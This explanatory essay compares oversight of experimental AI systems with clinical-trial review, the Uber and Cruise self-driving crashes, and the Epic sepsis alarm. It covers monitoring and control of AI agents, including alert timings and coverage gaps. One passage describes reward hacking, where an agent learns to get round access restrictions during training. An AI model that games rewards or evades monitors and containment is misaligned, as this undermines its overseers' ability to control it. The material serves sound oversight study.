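# Oversight failures in the deployment of experimental AI systems

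## What oversight of an experimental AI system consists of

Oversight of an AI system means the arrangements through which people decide what it may do, watch what it does and stop it when it goes wrong. Oversight is most needed while the system is experimental, before independent evidence has established how it behaves in the setting where people use it. Medicine developed similar arrangements over several decades, and they make a useful comparison.

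Before a company can test a new drug on patients, an ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) has to review its plan. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) rules out enrolling anyone until the committee has documented its approval. In many trials with serious risks, a data monitoring board then examines the results as they come in and can recommend that the company stop. By contrast, an AI agent, meaning an AI model that uses tools such as a command line or a browser to pursue a task over many steps, may start work once a single team decides it should. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) says such decisions inside a company can go ahead "without external accountability".

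### Experimental systems and kinds of deployment

Whether a system counts as experimental depends on the setting as much as on the system. Drug regulators take a similar view. The EMA treats even an approved medicine as investigational when a trial uses it for an unapproved purpose. Similarly, a model with a good record as a chat assistant becomes experimental again when a company gives it a command line and lets it run unsupervised for two days. Calling a system experimental is not a criticism. People have to try unproven things to learn about them, and the question is under what conditions they should do so.

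Deployment here means any use in which a system can affect people or systems outside the team that built it. This definition is more useful for thinking about oversight than the ordinary one, which is releasing a product. Public release is the most visible kind of deployment. Even a careless release attracts some scrutiny afterward, because customers can complain, journalists can probe the product and researchers can publish what they find.

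Internal use attracts much less oversight than public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. The version staff use may have different safeguards and wider permissions than the product, and the company may use it to help build the next model. For that reason, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that what a company runs internally today shapes what the public gets later. Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of internal use "appears absent", but conceded that no public evidence showed whether companies applied much scrutiny or little. Their complaint is partly about how little outsiders can find out.

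The remaining kind of deployment is a test that can reach the outside world. An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. In a sealed environment it affects nobody else and is not a deployment, but it becomes one as soon as the system can reach another organisation's computers, a public road, or a person who never agreed to take part. This is obvious when a self-driving test car is on a city street, but an agent's reach depends on network connections and passwords. The team may be mistaken about these, and so can deploy a system without having decided to.

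### The layers of oversight

Stix and colleagues recommend stacking several incomplete protections, following the "Swiss cheese" model from accident research. Every layer has holes, and an accident gets through only where the holes line up. This works only if the holes are in different places. If six layers all rely on the belief that a test environment has no route to the internet, they give little more protection than one.

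Oversight starts with the team's own risk assessment, written before the system runs, which describes what the system could do, whom it could affect and what would be a reason to stop. For the most capable models, this assessment relies heavily on evaluations. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, these typically test whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate sophisticated cyberattacks or carry out AI research autonomously; some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control. A more demanding form of assessment is the safety case, long used in safety-critical industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. Risk assessment fails as a safeguard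 when the system ends up running in a context the assessment didn't cover, or when the team regards the run as a mere test and writes no assessment.

Evaluation can also fail because nobody thought of the behaviour that later caused trouble. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, let some of its staff use a model built for long tasks and saw failures that its evaluations had missed. It paused access, and concluded in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. Its remedy is limited use under close monitoring, with the ability to pause or roll back. The reasoning is similar to that of a drug trial, which exposes a few people to something unproven to learn about it. But this argument supports limited use only where the monitoring exists and somebody can pull the system back.

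Containment limits what the system can access or affect, whatever it attempts. Software is usually contained with restrictions on passwords and network access and a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside it. Other systems have cruder equivalents, such as a closed test track or a small group of users who know what they are using. Containment fails when there is a way out that nobody has written down, for instance because someone granted an exception for convenience and no one reconsidered it. A team that looks only at test scores can miss this failure, because the test keeps producing them.

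Monitoring means watching a system while it runs, with someone able and obliged to stop it. A log that an engineer reads a week later may help an investigation, but it can't prevent harm in the meantime. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives unusually specific figures for a monitoring system. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine its actions and available reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. If a critical security boundary seems to be at stake, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes.

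On those figures, an agent could keep running for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. That is faster than any committee could meet, but an agent can do a lot in an hour. The figures also come from the company itself, and expecting staff to pause a run is a weaker safeguard than a switch that stops it automatically. Monitoring also costs money. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use. A developer therefore always has an incentive to leave some runs unmonitored, and OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier monitoring did not cover all the runs in which models had tools.

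Monitoring can fail because of gaps in coverage. It can also fail for organisational reasons, as when an engineer notices something odd but has no authority to stop the run, and nobody with that authority hears about it. Long tasks are difficult to monitor because an agent can take a series of steps that each look acceptable but together amount to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI responded by building a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can pause the session.

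Internal sign-off gives the decision to go ahead to someone other than the people who want to run the system, and that person needs criteria. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include commitments to halt deployment, or even development, if dangerous capabilities appear before adequate protections do. Stix and colleagues propose adding a board and a team inside each company to supervise internal deployment in particular. Sign-off fails when management has fixed the launch date before the review begins, or when the approver's own success depends on the launch. It also fails where the procedure does not apply. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that the company has deployed externally, but only "in some cases" those it uses internally.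 Unless another procedure covers them, the remaining internal uses may go ahead without sign-off.

### Independent review and investigation

In an independent review, the people who examine a system do not answer to the team responsible for it. Medicine has two models for this, and the ethics committee is the stronger. EMA's guideline recommends that the committee have at least five members, including one whose main interest is outside the medical sciences and one from outside the institution. The investigator and the sponsor (the company or body responsible for the trial) may give the committee information, but only members independent of both may vote. Once the trial has begun, the researchers need fresh approval for any substantial change, unless they must act immediately to remove a hazard to participants. The committee reviews the trial again at intervals that depend on the risk, and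 it can suspend or end its approval. Ethics committees also review research outside medicine. For example, one reviewed a University of Zurich study before the researchers tested AI-written persuasion on Reddit users.

A data monitoring board has only advisory power over a clinical trial. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the trial's sponsor sets up the board and decides whether to follow its recommendation to continue, change or stop the trial. FDA regulations require a board only for certain emergency trials that proceed without every participant's consent, but the agency strongly recommends one wherever participants risk death or serious illness. The guidance is non-binding and, as a draft, not yet in effect.

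The board is often the only group that can see the accumulating results separated by treatment, while the sponsor and the doctors remain blind to them. FDA recommends that the board put its advice and reasons in writing, in a form that can go to ethics committees and to the agency. A sponsor can still ignore a recommendation to stop, but there would be a written record of the board's advice and reasons.

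Board members must take no part in designing or running the trial, and they should have no significant financial tie to the sponsor apart from payment for serving. FDA admits that too strict a reading would exclude the researchers who know the field best. The same problem probably arises for AI, because many of the people with relevant expertise are developers or their close collaborators.

The closest equivalent to these bodies in AI is the outside evaluator, an organisation that tests a developer's model under contract or by agreement. Outside evaluators may see less of the model than the developer does. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that government bodies and outside evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards in place, possibly because they had little access to other versions. Independent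 review fails when the reviewer sees too little, when the review comes after the decision, or when the team departs from the plan the reviewer saw.

Review can also be too slow. FDA doubts the value of a board in a short trial, where enrolment and follow-up may end before the members can usefully meet. For such trials it suggests pausing before each dose increase, or using an independent monitor who can act quickly. Both measures are easier to apply to agents than a board is. A developer could pause before widening an agent's access, and could give someone outside the team the means to watch the run live and the authority to halt it.

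Reporting and investigation come last, after something has gone wrong. In a drug trial, the researchers must promptly tell the ethics committee about serious and unexpected reactions that the drug may have caused. When an incident involves an AI system, the owners of the affected computers need to know, and often so do other developers with similar models. A root-cause investigation then traces the incident to the technical and organisational conditions that allowed it, as a crash investigator independent of the carmaker does after a fatal accident. Reporting has failed if the victim has to discover the incident without being told. An investigation is weak if only the developer's staff can read the logs, because nobody else can check their account.

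### Training, evaluation and switched-off safeguards

Agents strain these arrangements partly because of how developers train them. A language model first learns from a large body of text. Developers then commonly use reinforcement learning to improve its performance on tasks. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (often another program) scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of action that led to high scores more likely. Tasks such as programming require a computer, so the model runs commands in a sandbox during training. An agent may therefore act on real machines long before anyone considers releasing it.

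The score is only a stand-in for what the designers want. Reward hacking means earning a high score by a route they did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known example from a boat-racing game, in which the agent was supposed to finish the course but could also collect rewards by hitting targets along the way. With no fault in the software, it learned to hit the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. A programming agent might do the equivalent by finding the answer on a public website, which is usually harmless. Oversight is a concern because a restriction on access can also stand between the agent and a high score. If getting round such restrictions earns a reward in training, training makes that behaviour more likely.

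To measure a model, developers often deliberately remove its production safeguards, which are the filters, instructions and monitors that a company runs on its public products. A model that refuses every request to break into a computer will do badly on a hacking test, and evaluators will learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. Bowen and colleagues say someone could do this by wording requests to evade the safeguards, retraining the model through a service the company offers, or stealing the model. They therefore want companies to test a version that refuses nothing, and to build one if none exists. They also want results with the safeguards on, because a dangerous model that reliably refuses harmful requests needs different precautions from a model that is harmless to begin with.

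METR's common elements also include the aim of measuring full capability. OpenAI gives this aim as its reason for running a cybersecurity evaluation without the production classifiers, which are programs that keep its models from pursuing high-risk activity. It relied instead on what it described as a highly isolated environment.

This seems right as an argument about measurement, but it makes safety depend entirely on containment and monitoring. A capable model without refusals or filters will attempt much of what its task calls for, including attacks if the task is hacking. Only the sandbox then keeps those attacks from reaching outside computers, and if it fails, only the people monitoring the model can stop them. The case for removing safeguards is strongest in evaluations of dangerous capabilities, where a containment failure could also do the most harm.

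The argument for switching off refusals and filters does not extend to a monitor that looks for activity outside the sandbox. Refusals and filters distort the result because they change what the model attempts. The monitor affects the result only if it stops a run, and a run in which the model has left the sandbox is no longer a fair measurement anyway. Since August 2026, OpenAI has required monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning in which models above a set level of capability use tools.

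## Self-driving test cars: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

A company testing a self-driving car on a city street cannot isolate it from the public, so the safety of pedestrians and other drivers depends on how well the car brakes and how closely someone watches it. Both protections failed in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

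The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, took 20 months to establish the cause of the 2018 Uber crash. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. The system followed a mapped 11.2-mile loop using cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. One employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system and take over in an emergency.

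### The last 5.6 seconds

The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead and the car was travelling at 44 mph, just under the speed limit. The software then kept changing its classification of her and its prediction of her path.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
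| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
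| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; too late to steer around it; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's lane; alert sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |

These changes mattered because the software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for that kind of object. The typical goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was to continue along the lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and started again. It assigned no goal to an unknown object and assumed the object would stay where it was. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never tracked her continuously for long enough to predict her path.

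Uber had also not built into the software any assumption that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only if it classified someone as a pedestrian and tracked them continuously, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber can't have thought such crossings were rare, because it used motorised dummies to train its operators for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

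The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, before any braking harder than about 0.7 g (seven-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity). The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software could check the hazard, or the operator could take control, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. At that speed, the car travelled about 19 metres during the pause.

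When it ended, the car still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the impact, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

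### How Uber had set up the test

The Volvo came from the factory with a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. Uber's setup turned them off whenever its own system was driving. The two companies told the NTSB that this was because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

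Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with the factory system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations were the carmaker's own and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a physical test supports them. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, where a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. By December 2018, Uber had fixed the incompatibility by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which system should have priority when both tried to brake.

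Uber had also removed the second person from its test cars. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and another to record anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver and installed a tablet that made recording easier. It told the NTSB that this let it put more test cars on the road. Other companies, including Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). A second person might have seen Herzberg, and would have made the driver less likely to watch television at the wheel.

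Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 people but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also managed safety, so the same person was responsible for keeping the test programme running and judging its risks. The NTSB also found that Uber applied some of its existing safety rules only sporadically. For example, it had never tested the operator for drugs, even after the crash, though its own policy required this.

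The group's earlier crashes gave only limited warning. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. One test car struck a bent post in a bicycle lane, and another hit a parked car after its operator swerved to avoid oncoming traffic. In the remaining two incidents, passing pedestrians vandalised the test car. This list gave no indication of how the car would respond to someone crossing in the dark or what the operator was doing, and a manager who looked only at it could have concluded that other drivers were the problem.

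### The human operator as a monitor

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. An inward-facing camera recorded her looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the impact. The last time, she looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

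The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. Its investigators found that the road was much better lit than it looks in the dashboard video, where Herzberg seems to emerge from the dark about two seconds before the car hits her. Four nights later, under the same lighting, a police officer driving the same car could see a similarly dressed colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

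The operator was breaking one of Uber's most serious rules, but NTSB also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. People who supervise a system that rarely fails gradually watch it less carefully and become worse at noticing failures. This operator had completed the same route in autonomous mode 73 times. NTSB cites evidence of such complacency from air traffic control, aviation and the grounding of a passenger ship. Human supervision therefore tends to become a weaker safeguard as the technology improves.

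Her task was difficult even for an attentive operator. Uber told operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, but expected them to intervene only when a collision was imminent. So they had to judge, within a second or two, whether the car had detected a hazard and was about to respond.

Uber had cameras in the cars, so it could have checked whether its operators were coping. Supervisors rarely watched the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. But investigators found no sign that, before the crash, anyone had reviewed videos of the operator involved. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

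### What the state and federal rules required

Arizona barely regulated companies that tested with a person in the car. Its 2015 executive order required only that someone be able to direct the vehicle if necessary. A new order, issued 17 days before the crash, required companies testing empty cars to declare in writing that they met certain conditions, but the state had no process for checking the declarations. Uber always had someone in the car, so it did not have to submit anything.

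The federal government also relied on voluntary assurances. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for vehicles, invited developers to publish a self-assessment covering 12 areas of safety, but neither approved nor publicly evaluated the results. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. Uber submitted its own in November 2018, almost eight months after the crash. Switching off the Volvo's emergency braking broke no federal standard, because no standard required emergency braking.

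NHTSA usually regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. This division was part of the problem because a test car is both vehicle and driver, so federal and state regulators could each assume that the other was responsible.

### NTSB's findings and what followed

NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and inadequate measures against complacency as contributing factors, and said all three resulted from an inadequate safety culture. It also named Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine. Placing the operator's failure ahead of Uber's is debatable, because NTSB itself concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation,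 and Uber should therefore have planned for an inattentive operator. In a separate statement, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg called the crash "predictable and avoidable."

NTSB's method helps explain why so much is known about this case. The agency does not assign fault or legal liability, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages, so a company has less to lose by cooperating. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were all formal parties to the investigation, which gave NTSB access to their data and staff. To check what it was told, NTSB compared Uber's records with data from the Volvo's modules, obtained the operator's streaming records through the police, and sent investigators to examine the road at night. The operator said she had been using the company tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not. Some researchers want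 a similar investigator for AI.

NTSB can recommend changes but cannot require them. It asked NHTSA to make the self-assessments compulsory and to evaluate them. It asked Arizona to require an application on how a developer would manage the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review it before granting a permit. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same, and told Uber to finish building a formal safety management system. In December 2019, NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to respond within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) replied in March. At the time of NTSB's report, Arizona had not tightened its rules, and other companies could still test there as Uber had.

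Uber stopped all public-road testing the day after the crash and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car had two operators again, and a camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds. Uber removed the one-second pause and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed. The company set up a safety department independent of the development team, and any employee could ask for testing to stop. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

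Only the operator faced criminal charges. A county prosecutor announced in 2019 that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

### Cruise in San Francisco

By 2023, some companies had removed the operator from the car. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was running a paid driverless taxi service in San Francisco, with remote staff who could assist the cars. On the evening of 2 October, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who had entered a crosswalk against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Nissan's driver fled.

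The Cruise car stopped, then moved forward again and dragged the woman about 20 feet. Cruise explained that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a collision it classified as minor, and it could travel up to 100 feet while looking for a safe place to stop. Like Uber's software, it made a classification error and then responded as its designers intended for that classification, but the Cruise car had no operator on board who might have stopped it.

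Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine how it had dealt with the authorities afterwards, and published the findings (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. They did not interview the regulators or assess whether the cars were safe. The inquiry was much narrower than the NTSB's, and the company under investigation was paying for it. Even so, it produced an unusually detailed record of who knew about the dragging and when.

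At 3:45 on the morning after the crash, Cruise's director of systems integrity told colleagues in a 77-person group chat that the car had apparently moved with the woman underneath it. Staff discussed this at a 6:00 meeting attended by more than 100 employees, and senior leaders discussed it at another meeting at 6:45. The leaders decided not to correct the company's public statement. They were preoccupied with correcting early news coverage that had wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first collision. Well into the afternoon, Cruise's press staff showed journalists a video that ended at the moment of impact and told them that the car had come to a complete stop immediately afterwards.

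That day engineers also asked whether Cruise should take its cars off the road until they could improve how the cars detected people underneath or very close to them. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

### What Cruise told the regulators

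Cruise contacted regulators quickly. It planned to play the full 45-second video at the meetings without commentary, then answer any questions. Staff preparing for the NHTSA meeting on 3 October knew this would be difficult. According to notes taken beforehand, the company's deputy general counsel considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly" and thought Cruise would need to explain it.

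Cruise's employees didn't explain the video. The one presenting it had a poor internet connection, and the picture kept freezing or going blank. On one attempt he stopped the video to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, even when the participants agreed, probably in reference to the rescue, that the last thing anyone would want was for a car to move with a pedestrian underneath.

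Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video at 1:40 that afternoon, less than three hours after the meeting. An hour later it filed the written crash report that federal rules required, which left out the dragging. The paralegal who drafted the report did not know about the dragging. The deputy general counsel and the communications director, whose approval company policy required, were among those who received the draft, and nobody pointed out the omission. An update was due ten days after the crash. The same paralegal, who had authority to decide alone whether anything had changed, reported that there were no updates. Cruise described the dragging only in its 30-day report, after consulting GM.

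The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said Cruise had shown it only part of the video and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise employees said they had played all of it. A forensic review could not determine which version the DMV saw. San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments saw the full video without technical trouble and, according to Cruise staff, discussed the dragging with the company.

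The lawyers found no evidence that Cruise had set out to deceive its regulators. They blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the first day, which is evidence against a plan to hide everything, but a regulator should not have to discover the most serious fact about a crash by watching a video. Dan Luu, who published a summary of the law firm's report, thought the conduct the lawyers condemned was normal in the technology industry, and probably more open than at most large technology companies. If he is right, replacing Cruise's managers would not solve the problem, because other companies would treat their regulators the same way.

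### Penalties and the crash-reporting order

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services, also suspended its permit, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024). Cruise then paused its driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive and other senior managers resigned, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). By January, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened inquiries. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise could be fined $1.5 million over allegations of a cover-up and had offered $75,000.

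Cruise paid the utilities commission $112,500. In September 2024 it agreed to a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA over its incomplete crash reports. Two months later it admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine, under an agreement that let it avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions. That admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion about intent. The suspensions probably cost Cruise far more than the fines did. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

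The incomplete reports violated a federal rule that had not existed when Herzberg died. In 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. For automated driving systems, it covered crashes that caused injury or property damage if the system had been in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. In 2023 a company had to report a serious crash within one day and update the report at 10 days. The written account had to cover what happened before, during and after the crash. Some Cruise employees thought they needed to describe only the collision itself, but the lawyers rejected that reading. AI developers also have reporting duties, which differ from place to place.

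NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, and they no longer need to report a crash that injures nobody and causes less than $1,000 of damage. A longer deadline may produce more accurate reports, but a dangerous fleet could also stay on the road longer before the regulator learns of the danger. In 2023, more than 100 Cruise employees had the missing information hours before the company submitted its first report, so lack of time was not the problem. Cruise had left the report to someone who did not have that information.

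### Whether strict review costs lives

In testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB put American road deaths in 2018 at 36,560 and linked most of them to human error. In the San Francisco crash, too, a human driver hit the woman first. If automated cars will eventually drive better than people, each year of delay means more deaths, and developers can't finish the technology without testing it on real roads. On this view, a regulator that makes testing slow and expensive may prevent a few deaths now but cause many more later.

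This is a serious argument, but it depends on cars that are safer than human drivers, and a test car has not yet been proven to be. Cruise said that its cars had covered more than five million miles before they first injured a pedestrian. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2018, or roughly 90 million for every death. At that rate, human drivers would cover Cruise's distance about 18 times for each death, so the absence of deaths over five million miles is very weak evidence that its cars were safer. Waymo, another robotaxi company, has since published comparisons covering tens of millions of driverless miles, in which its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo's own researchers produced the comparisons, but they relied partly on the crash reports that NHTSA's order requires, so mandatory reporting can help a safe company show that its cars are safe.

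The argument is also weak against the specific safeguards that Uber lacked. Uber could have reviewed the videos it was already recording without driving fewer miles. Removing the second operator did allow more cars to run, but the crash then stopped Uber's road testing for nine months.

Permit reviews don't seem to have stopped companies from testing. California required an application and had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator by January 2019. Pennsylvania's permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing there obtained one after the state asked each of them for more information. The effect of these reviews on safety is much less clear. The NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured it, and Cruise held a California permit when its car dragged a woman along the street.

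## A sepsis alarm used in hospitals before outside validation

The Epic Sepsis Model was running in hundreds of American hospitals before an independent study showed that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at one of them. The public learned of Uber's and Cruise's failures because their cars hit people, but a hospital alarm can fail for years without any such event.

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and confusion, have many other causes. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, designed a model to warn staff before sepsis set in. Several times an hour, the model takes data from the patient's record, weights each item and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100.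 Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

### How the model spread

Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic released it in 2018. By 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals used it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Adoption was easy because more than half of American hospitals and health systems already kept their records in Epic's software, so they needed no new supplier and the data was already in place.

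These hospitals had little evidence of the model's accuracy beyond Epic's own. The researchers who later tested it complained that the growth of such products had created "an underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". A hospital that turned on the alarm without testing it was using an experimental system on its patients, though its staff probably considered the alarm a finished product.

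No regulator had to review the model before hospitals used it. Makers of medical devices often need the FDA's permission to sell their products. But FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a device. It is doubtful whether a sepsis alarm qualifies for the exemption. In practice, tools that continuously monitor patients for sepsis have "historically sat outside FDA oversight", according to Bayesian Health (2026), which sells a competing tool.

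### The first outside study

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (6.6%).

The researchers counted a score of six or higher as an alert, which was within the range Epic recommended. At that threshold, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations. It caught 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were correct, was 12%. The other 6,128 alerts were false, about seven for every correct one.

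Patients with an alert had a 12% chance of having or developing sepsis, compared with 6.6% for all patients and 5.4% for those without an alert. But doctors were already treating many of the patients who were correctly flagged. Only 183 of those 843 patients had not received antibiotics in time, so about one alert in 38 might have changed a patient's treatment.

Sensitivity and positive predictive value both depend on the threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen hospitalisation with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. Epic had claimed 0.76 to 0.83, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

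Much of this gap arose because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic identified cases by billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes alone were imprecise and did not capture what matters to patients. A hospital that saw only the higher figure could not have known that it depended on how Epic defined sepsis.

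### Why staff could not see the failure

The model's failures were not visible, because a nurse who receives no alert sees what she would have seen without the model. If the patient then gets worse, staff can attribute it to the infection and have no reason to suspect the software. Doctors also recognised many of the missed cases themselves, which protected the patients but hid how poorly the model was working. The study measured the model's accuracy and did not establish whether any patient died because it failed.

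False alarms are easier to notice than missed cases. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses had reported too many of them, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The complaints did not prove that the model was inaccurate, because even correct alerts can overwhelm staff when a ward is full of very sick people. They also did not show how many sepsis cases the model was missing.

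To find out that the sepsis model missed two cases in three, someone had to identify every sepsis case in the hospital by a definition that did not depend on the alarm, and then look up the model's scores. At Uber, a supervisor could have discovered the problem by watching a few of the operator's videos, but watching individual patients more closely would not have revealed the sepsis model's miss rate. Incident reports would not have helped much either, because staff can report only what they recognise as an incident.

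### Reading the doctors' own suspicions

Even the cases the model caught may overstate its value. A doctor who suspects sepsis typically orders blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics. These orders go into the patient's record, and Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, so the score may rise because the doctor has already acted. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis an hour later, a conventional evaluation counts the score as a successful early prediction.

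Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested for this problem in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), using 77,582 hospitalisations at the same Michigan hospital. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of them. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The researchers therefore calculated the model's accuracy three times, using progressively earlier scores.

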